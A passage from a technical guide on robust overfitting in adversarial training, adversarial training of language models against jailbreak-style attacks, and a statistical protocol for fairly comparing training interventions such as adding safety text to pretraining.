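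**Adversarial weight perturbation** works like the sharpness-aware minimization described earlier, but uses the loss on attacked images. On the small network, it beats ordinary adversarial training by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 7.5 at the last. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced the method, reports gains of 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 10.3 at the last. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. The larger gain at the last checkpoint is consistent with that, but the method also slightly improves the best checkpoint.

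Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, lowers the learning rate less sharply and keeps the model's predictions close to those of its averaged weights. It scores highest in every column, though tests by other teams would be stronger evidence.

**Changes to the images** can look more or less useful depending on whether the model's weights are averaged. Rice and colleagues had found that mixup, which blends pairs of training images, was no better than early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) also found that mixup's best checkpoint was clearly less robust than that of simple cropping. With weight averaging, however, mixup beat cropping, because its robustness did not decline and the average could keep improving. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, did better still, beating cropping by 3.1 points. In tests by Wang and colleagues,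 averaging with CutMix nearly eliminated the decline in the small network, but the large one still lost 1.5 points.

**Training settings** are harder to judge because Pang and colleagues report most of their results only at the best checkpoint. Moderate label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, added 0.5 to 1 point at that checkpoint. Models with low weight decay learned faster but overfit sooner. High weight decay still gave better results when the team lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, so its benefit does not come only from delaying overfitting.

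A more recent re-test, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), puts over twenty methods on the same architecture and schedule. It compares ordinary multi-step adversarial training with faster methods that attack in one step. Pan and Yao chose every checkpoint on validation data and averaged three runs. They report that good one-step methods can match or surpass the multi-step baseline. The leading ones scored about 50% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% for the baseline.

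But the benchmark applies weight averaging to the one-step methods, and the 44.3% baseline seems to lack it. In a separate entry, the same baseline with averaging scored 50.5%. The best one-step methods therefore come within half a point of the multi-step baseline in less than half the training time, which is useful, but they do not make models more robust than the baseline does.

### Why robustness declines

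Lowering the learning rate is a direct cause of overfitting, at least on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues trained a network without lowering the rate, its robustness stayed level to the end. Whenever they lowered it, overfitting followed immediately, and larger drops made it worse. How low the rate is probably matters more than the drop itself. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, robustness began to fall before any drop.

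Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. Suppose an attack on a training image of a dog adds a faint texture typical of cats. At a high learning rate, the model can't fit such details and continues to misclassify many attacked images. At a low rate, it memorises the texture as a sign of a dog. An attacker can then make the model classify a new image of a cat as a dog by adding a texture typical of cats.

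Their measurements support this account. After the learning rate dropped, the model correctly classified most of the attacked training images it had previously misclassified, compared with fewer than a quarter when the rate stayed high. The model had also often mistaken dogs for cats in training, and after the drop it became more likely to mistake cats for dogs in testing.

Newer work adds detail without settling the cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that were robust at the peak but not later. The model still classified them correctly without an attack, so it had kept the useful features but moved its decision boundary too close to those images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much less overfitting when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially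 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the decline to the worst-case objective itself and reports that a different formulation eliminates it.

Robust overfitting depends on the amount of data. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it disappeared when they added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10. The amount of data probably also explains why annealing is safer in language-model pretraining. In 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a model trains on each original image 200 times. A language model trains on most text only once or a few times, so fitting the training data more closely usually helps on new text too.

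A different failure can also ruin the last checkpoint when training uses a one-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the model stayed robust to the attack used in training. Testing the training images with a stronger attack reveals this failure but would not reveal robust overfitting, because in that case robustness on the training images does improve.

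### Language models

Adversarial training of language models has not shown the same pattern so far. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), researchers repeatedly attacked models by adding strings of text to their inputs, then trained the models on the successful attacks. Further rounds kept improving robustness and brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. The models were also more robust to a stronger version of the attack.

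Two other studies point the same way, but neither was designed to track robustness as the learning rate falls over a long run. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that stronger adversarial training consistently made search and reward models more robust to attacks that swap or alter words. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) varied the length of the attack strings, from 5 to 50 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing.

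These results are weak evidence that language models are immune to robust overfitting, because each new round of attacks supplies fresh training examples. In image classifiers, robust overfitting develops over many passes through the same images. A closer test would train a language model for many epochs on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with new attacks on them in each epoch. One branch would keep the learning rate constant and another would lower it partway through. Researchers would attack every checkpoint on both the training prompts and a held-out set. If attack success fell after the learning rate dropped, then later rose on the held-out prompts but not on the training prompts, language models would have the same problem.

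## A protocol for running and judging comparisons

Suppose a team wants to know whether adding safety text to the pretraining data makes a chat model refuse harmful requests more often. The team should choose the measure, the training lengths and the threshold for success before it trains anything, because after seeing the results it could easily choose ones that make the safety text look effective.

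### Name the state in which people will use the model

The ranking of two arms can change between the annealed base model, the fine-tuned model and the quantized model, so the team should score both arms in the state its claim is about.

| The claim is about | Score every arm | Tune separately for each arm |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | After annealing | Pretraining settings |
| A chat model | After fine-tuning | Pretraining settings and fine-tuning learning rate |
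| A compressed model | After quantization to the planned number of bits | The same settings, judged after quantization |
| Resistance to tampering | After a fine-tuning or relearning test | The same settings, plus the test's own learning rate and length |

Scores from earlier stages are still worth keeping, since they show where a difference arises.

The team also has to name one main measure, because loss and task scores can favour different arms. In *ArchSpace*, the pretraining run with the lowest final loss did not come first on any of seven further benchmarks when compared with two close alternatives. (Several of the scores were near guessing, so this is only a mild warning.)

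### Choose the data ratios

Each arm needs at least two data ratios and preferably three. One should be 1×, the compute-optimal length, so that others can compare the result with published work. Another should be several times longer, because some methods only speed up early progress.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with POET on a model with 130 million parameters. POET trains a network by applying learned rotations to fixed random weights. Its loss was lower than AdamW's by 0.370 at 0.59 billion tokens (about 0.2×) and by 0.061 at 2 billion (0.8×), but higher by 0.008 at 6 billion (2.3×) and by 0.019 at 30 billion (11.6×). The paper describes POET's lead as an early advantage that did not last through a completed schedule, so schedule state may have contributed to the reversal.

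The longer run matters more if developers will train the final model far beyond 1×, as they do with most small models meant for heavy use. It also matters more if the intervention's effect might fade or take time to appear, which is a real possibility for safety data introduced early. The 1× result matters more if the final model will be close to compute-optimal.

A few well-separated run lengths, such as 1×, 3× and 8×, are more useful than several close together. The longest run needs its own tuning. In ArchSpace, a formula fitted to short runs predicted a best learning rate of about 0.0008 for a run at 6.5×, but the actual best rate was 3.6 times higher.

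### Give each arm equal tuning, judged at the endpoint

Tuning can decide a comparison. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated an experiment in which Adam had done worse than plain gradient descent on an image classifier. The original researchers had tuned only the learning rate. When Choi and colleagues also tuned two other settings, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In a replication of another study, Adam did worse than gradient descent with momentum at first, but better after more tuning.

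Each arm should get the same number of tuning trials over a range that suits it, and the arms may end up with quite different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap one of them. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the researchers should extend the range until the best value falls inside it.

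In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how many trials this can take. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings and tried to fit a scaling law to the best runs. The law was not visible with 4 or 16 configurations at each size, but it appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256.

Larger models were easier to tune. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within a generous 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% with 134 million parameters. If p is the share of good configurations, the chance that at least one of M random trials succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^M. A 73% chance of success takes 16 trials with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one.

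Lourie and colleagues also give a rule for what unequal effort costs. The expected distance from the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to

M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. With γ = 2, an arm that gets 4 trials ends up four times as far from its best loss as an arm that gets 16. If the well-tuned arm falls short by 0.01, the neglected one falls short by 0.04, and the well-tuned arm gains a false lead of 0.03.

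Trials for tuning the learning rate should be annealed runs, because the rate that performs best before annealing is usually lower than the one that performs best after it. Testing rates a factor of two apart is usually enough, because annealing reduces the harm from a badly chosen rate, as Attia and Koren showed.

ArchSpace allows a new architecture to reuse the baseline's best settings, which saves the computation of a new search. The full search for one baseline took about 11 times as much computation as a single run with the chosen settings. Reusing the settings favours the baseline, so a win for the new architecture is credible but a loss is inconclusive.

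Some unfair differences are not on any list of settings to tune. Hu and colleagues found that POET's released code stored the AdamW baseline's weights in low precision. When both methods used standard precision, POET's lead in a short run shrank from 0.031 to 0.009.

Choi and colleagues' study also suggests a way to check the tuning. Gradient descent with momentum becomes plain gradient descent when momentum is set to zero, so when properly tuned it can't do worse than plain gradient descent. Likewise, training with a safety penalty of weight zero is the same as training the baseline. If the best penalty run scores clearly worse than the baseline on the measure used for tuning, the search missed a better setting.

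### Anneal every arm over the same budget

The team should choose one unit for the budget, such as tokens, hours or compute, and plan every schedule to finish when that budget runs out. Trunks and branches reduce the training needed to compare several training lengths.

Skipping annealing can easily raise the loss by more than the effect under study. In ArchSpace's eleven pretraining runs, annealing lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.18, while the final losses all lay within 0.024 of each other.

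The choice of unit matters less when the arms run at similar speeds. Hu and colleagues' preferred method, which keeps the direction and length of each row of weights separate, processed 1.8% fewer tokens per second than Muon on a 360-million-parameter model. At equal tokens, its loss was 0.013 lower than Muon's. At equal hours, it would train on 1.8% fewer tokens, which would raise its loss by a little under 0.002 at the rate its loss was falling.

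### Set the difference that will count

Two runs that differ only in their random seed will not finish with the same loss. The team therefore needs several seeds per arm, ideally with the same starting weights and data order in both arms for each seed. It can then subtract the results seed by seed:

95% interval = average difference ± t · s/√n

Here n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five.

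Hu and colleagues tested whether models improve when rows of weights must stay at right angles to each other in groups of eight. At 2×, the constraint changed the loss by +0.0021, −0.0018 and +0.0022 across three seeds. The average change is +0.0008, with an interval from −0.0049 to +0.0065. The constraint showed no benefit, but the interval includes an improvement of nearly 0.005. With five seeds and the same spread, the interval would be half as wide.

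Before training, the team should also choose the smallest gain that would make the method worth using. If the whole interval is better than zero, the method helps. If the whole interval falls short of that gain, the method is not worth using, even if its true effect is slightly positive. If neither holds, the result is unresolved and the team needs more seeds.

For pretraining loss, a threshold in training time is more stable than one in loss. If an arm trails by g, and the baseline's loss falls by r each time its training doubles, the arm needs

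extra training = 2^(g/r) − 1

to catch up. When Hu and colleagues used groups of 32 rows, the deficit shrank from 0.0052 at 2× to 0.0024 at 16×, which looks like a problem going away. But the baseline's loss was also falling more slowly by then. The extra training needed was 6.0% at 2× and still 5.0% at 16×.

A team that can't repeat every arm can estimate seed noise by repeating a few. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and estimates the noise from repeated runs of five. It counts a difference in its main averages only if that difference is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that vary only in seed. Under the same rule, with the seed noise in the OpenEuroLLM study, two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.0076 for the difference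 to count.

The team has to measure noise on the test it will use. Three identical runs by Hu and colleagues differed by at most 0.0016 on ordinary web text but by 0.06 to 0.11 on code, mathematical writing and scientific papers. Fine-tuning also adds noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between fine-tuning runs with different seeds was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. If the two sources are independent, an error bar based only on the questions is about 40% too narrow.

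A team that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so it should name one main comparison in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the others.

### Test safety methods on annealed and unannealed bases

Testing a safety method requires one more control, because the method's effect may depend on whether the base model has been annealed. The team can check this with a two-by-two design that tests annealed and unannealed bases, each with and without the intervention.

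To test safety text in pretraining, the team builds the four models from two trunks, one trained with the safety text and one with neutral text in its place. Each trunk splits into two branches that train on the same tokens, one with annealing and one at the constant learning rate. All four models then get the same kind of fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned for each, and take the same safety test. If the intervention is itself a form of fine-tuning or unlearning, one trunk is enough, and the team applies the method to annealed and unannealed copies.

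Let the score be the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers. Then

effect = score without the intervention − score with it

interaction = effect on the annealed base − effect on the unannealed base

Here are three possible results, all with invented numbers:

| Invented result | Unannealed: without, with | Effect | Annealed: without, with | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
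| Effect persists | 40%, 25% | 15 | 44%, 30% | 14 | −1 |
| Effect shrinks | 40%, 25% | 15 | 30%, 27% | 3 | −12 |
| Effect reverses | 40%, 25% | 15 | 28%, 34% | −6 | −21 |

Suppose each cell has three seeds and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The standard error is 3·√(2/3) = 2.4 points for an effect and 3·√(4/3) = 3.5 points for the interaction, which combines four cells instead of two. The 95% intervals are about ±5.7 and ±8.0 points.

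If the effect persists, the team can recommend the intervention for annealed models, where it reduces harm by 14 ± 5.7 points. The interaction of −1 is less informative because its interval reaches −9, so annealing could still have removed more than half of the effect. Narrowing that interval to ±4 would take about nine seeds per cell.

In the case where the effect shrinks, the interaction of −12 is clearly different from zero, but the remaining effect of 3 points may not be. Much of the apparent benefit existed only on the unannealed base, perhaps because annealing alone made the baseline safer. A study that used only unannealed models would have greatly overstated the method's value.

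In the last case, the intervention makes annealed models worse by 6 points, just outside the margin of error. Developers who anneal their models shouldn't use it, however good it looked halfway through training. The team should repeat the comparison with new seeds before reporting that the method does harm.

Measuring effects in percentage points can also create an interaction between annealing and the intervention, even when the intervention's proportional effect is unchanged. If annealing halves the rate of harmful answers, from 40% to 20% without the intervention and from 25% to 12.5% with it, the effect falls from 15 points to 7.5. But the intervention still removes three-eighths of the harmful answers. The team should decide beforehand whether it cares about points or proportions, and report both.

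Repeating every cell of such a design is feasible. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which is not about safety, compares three ways of selecting data across a two-by-two grid of data sources and scales, with three seeds for each combination. The same selection method came first in every cell with every seed, which is much more convincing than a single win.

### Vary the fine-tuning or relearning test

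If the team claims that a method survives further training, the team should repeat the test at several learning rates and training lengths for each arm. Otherwise the method may have survived only at one convenient setting.

Hu and colleagues found a small reversal of this kind in an ordinary fine-tuning comparison. PSOFT, which rotates part of a model's weights, scored 0.19 accuracy points higher than a variant without the rotation constraint at a learning rate of 0.0004, and 0.64 points lower at 0.0008. Gaps this small could be chance, but researchers who tested only one of the two rates would have reported a definite winner.

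Three learning rates, spaced a factor of three apart, and three run lengths would be a reasonable start. With a constant learning rate, one run per rate covers all three lengths, because an attacker can stop at any point. If the learning rate decays to zero, each length needs a separate run, because the decay schedule depends on the run's length, as it does in pretraining. The team could use constant rates for the sweep, then repeat the most damaging setting for each arm with annealing and new seeds.

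The method is robust within the tested range if it leads at every setting. If it leads at only some, researchers should state which ones. Each arm's worst setting matters most when the threat is a deliberate attacker, while typical settings matter more when the concern is customers who fine-tune on harmless data.

### What a small study costs

We can estimate the compute this protocol needs from Hu and colleagues' measurements. Their 360-million-parameter model processed 2.13 million tokens per second on eight NVIDIA GB300 chips. At that speed, a 1× run of 7.2 billion tokens takes about 56 minutes, or 7.5 GPU-hours.

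Suppose the team compares two arms at 1×, 3× and 8×, with three seeds each, and anneals over the last 20% of every budget. It tries 16 configurations per arm at 1× and three learning rates per arm at 8×. It then tests annealed and unannealed bases at 8×.

| Part of the study | Calculation | Cost in 1× runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning at 1× | 2 arms × 16 configurations × 1 | 32.0 | 240 |
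| Tuning the learning rate at 8× | 2 arms × 3 rates × 8 | 48.0 | 360 |
| Trunks and annealed branches | 2 arms × 3 seeds × 8.8 | 52.8 | 396 |
| Unannealed branches at 8× | 2 arms × 3 seeds × 1.6 | 9.6 | 72 |
| Fine-tuning and safety tests | 72 runs × 50 million tokens | 0.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **142.9** | **1,072** |

That is under six days on one eight-GPU machine, not counting the time to generate and grade answers. More than half of it is tuning. But a model this small may not follow instructions well enough for a good refusal test. At the speed Hu and colleagues measured for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same study would take about 9,300 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on the same machine.

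A smaller version could use only 1× and 4×, two seeds, and eight configurations per arm at 1×, with no further tuning at 4×. It uses the equivalent of 36 short runs, or 270 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the full protocol's compute. In the two-by-two example, the interval would widen from ±5.7 to ±8.3 points for an effect and from ±8.0 to ±11.8 points for an interaction. The team could barely detect the shrinking effect and could no longer tell whether the last intervention did harm. Its chance of trying at least one configuration from the best tenth would fall from 81% to 57%, and it would learn nothing about training beyond 4×.

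Choosing less noisy benchmarks saves compute without this loss of certainty. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by the variation in scores between the last few checkpoints of one run. Benchmarks with a higher ratio tended to predict more accurately, from small models' scores, which training data would suit a model with 1 billion parameters (the correlation between ratio and accuracy was 0.79).

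The variation between a run's last checkpoints also closely tracked the variation between seeds across benchmarks, so it can show which tests are noisy without extra training. Using it in place of seeds is risky, however, because the last checkpoints are nearly identical when the learning rate falls to zero, and their small variation could make an unreliable result look precise.

### When full endpoints are too expensive

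Developers of the largest models can't afford to train even one extra endpoint of the final model, let alone several seeds of two arms, but they can run most of the protocol at a much smaller scale. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues point out that one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 with 34 million. By the same rule, the whole 360-million-parameter study above takes about as much compute as one 1× run with 4.3 billion parameters, and less than 0.4% of the compute for a 1× run with 70 billion.

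It is harder to tell whether small-scale results hold for larger models. Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the old question of where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. Experiments on small models correctly showed that placing them before each block's main computation works better. But predictions for much larger models depended on an assumption about the lowest loss each design could reach, and under one version of that assumption, the design that lost at small sizes was predicted to eventually win. Small experiments are therefore better at showing a trend near the tested sizes than at predicting which design will win at much larger ones. Annealing (lowering the learning rate) still helped, cutting the squared error of their scaling law's predictions on a larger model by 98%.

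Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, with the data held fixed. New data can change a model's abilities at a given loss. Adding safety text to pretraining changes the data, so small-scale evidence for it is weaker. Refusals may not even appear in very small models.

For safety data, developers should therefore confirm the result at least once near the final size. If the intervention belongs in the annealing phase or later, they can branch from the trunk they are already training, and two branches use a small fraction of the full run's compute. If it has to start early, they can test it at two or three smaller sizes, check that the effect isn't shrinking as models grow, and then include it in the next large model without a matched control. Including it this way may be sensible under uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the effect at full scale.

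When only unannealed checkpoints exist, the pilot described earlier can show which leads are large enough to trust. A paper that relies on these checkpoints should state the learning rate at the time of scoring and claim a ranking only for that point in training.

### Ten questions for reading a paper

1. In what state will people use the model, and did the researchers score it in that state?
2. What fraction of its peak was each arm's learning rate when they scored it?
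3. If the paper compares arms at equal hours or compute, did every schedule end when that budget ran out?
4. Did one arm get an extra training stage, weight averaging or a better number format?
5. How many configurations did the researchers try for each arm, and did they choose between them by annealed results?
6. Is any chosen setting at the edge of the range they searched?
7. Does the lead hold at more than one data ratio, including one close to the planned use?
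8. How many times did they repeat the training itself, and is the lead larger than two identical runs would often show?
9. Did they fix the main measure and the threshold in advance, and choose checkpoints without looking at the test set?
10. For a safety method, did a control get the same amount of further training, and did the fine-tuning or relearning test cover several learning rates and lengths for every arm?
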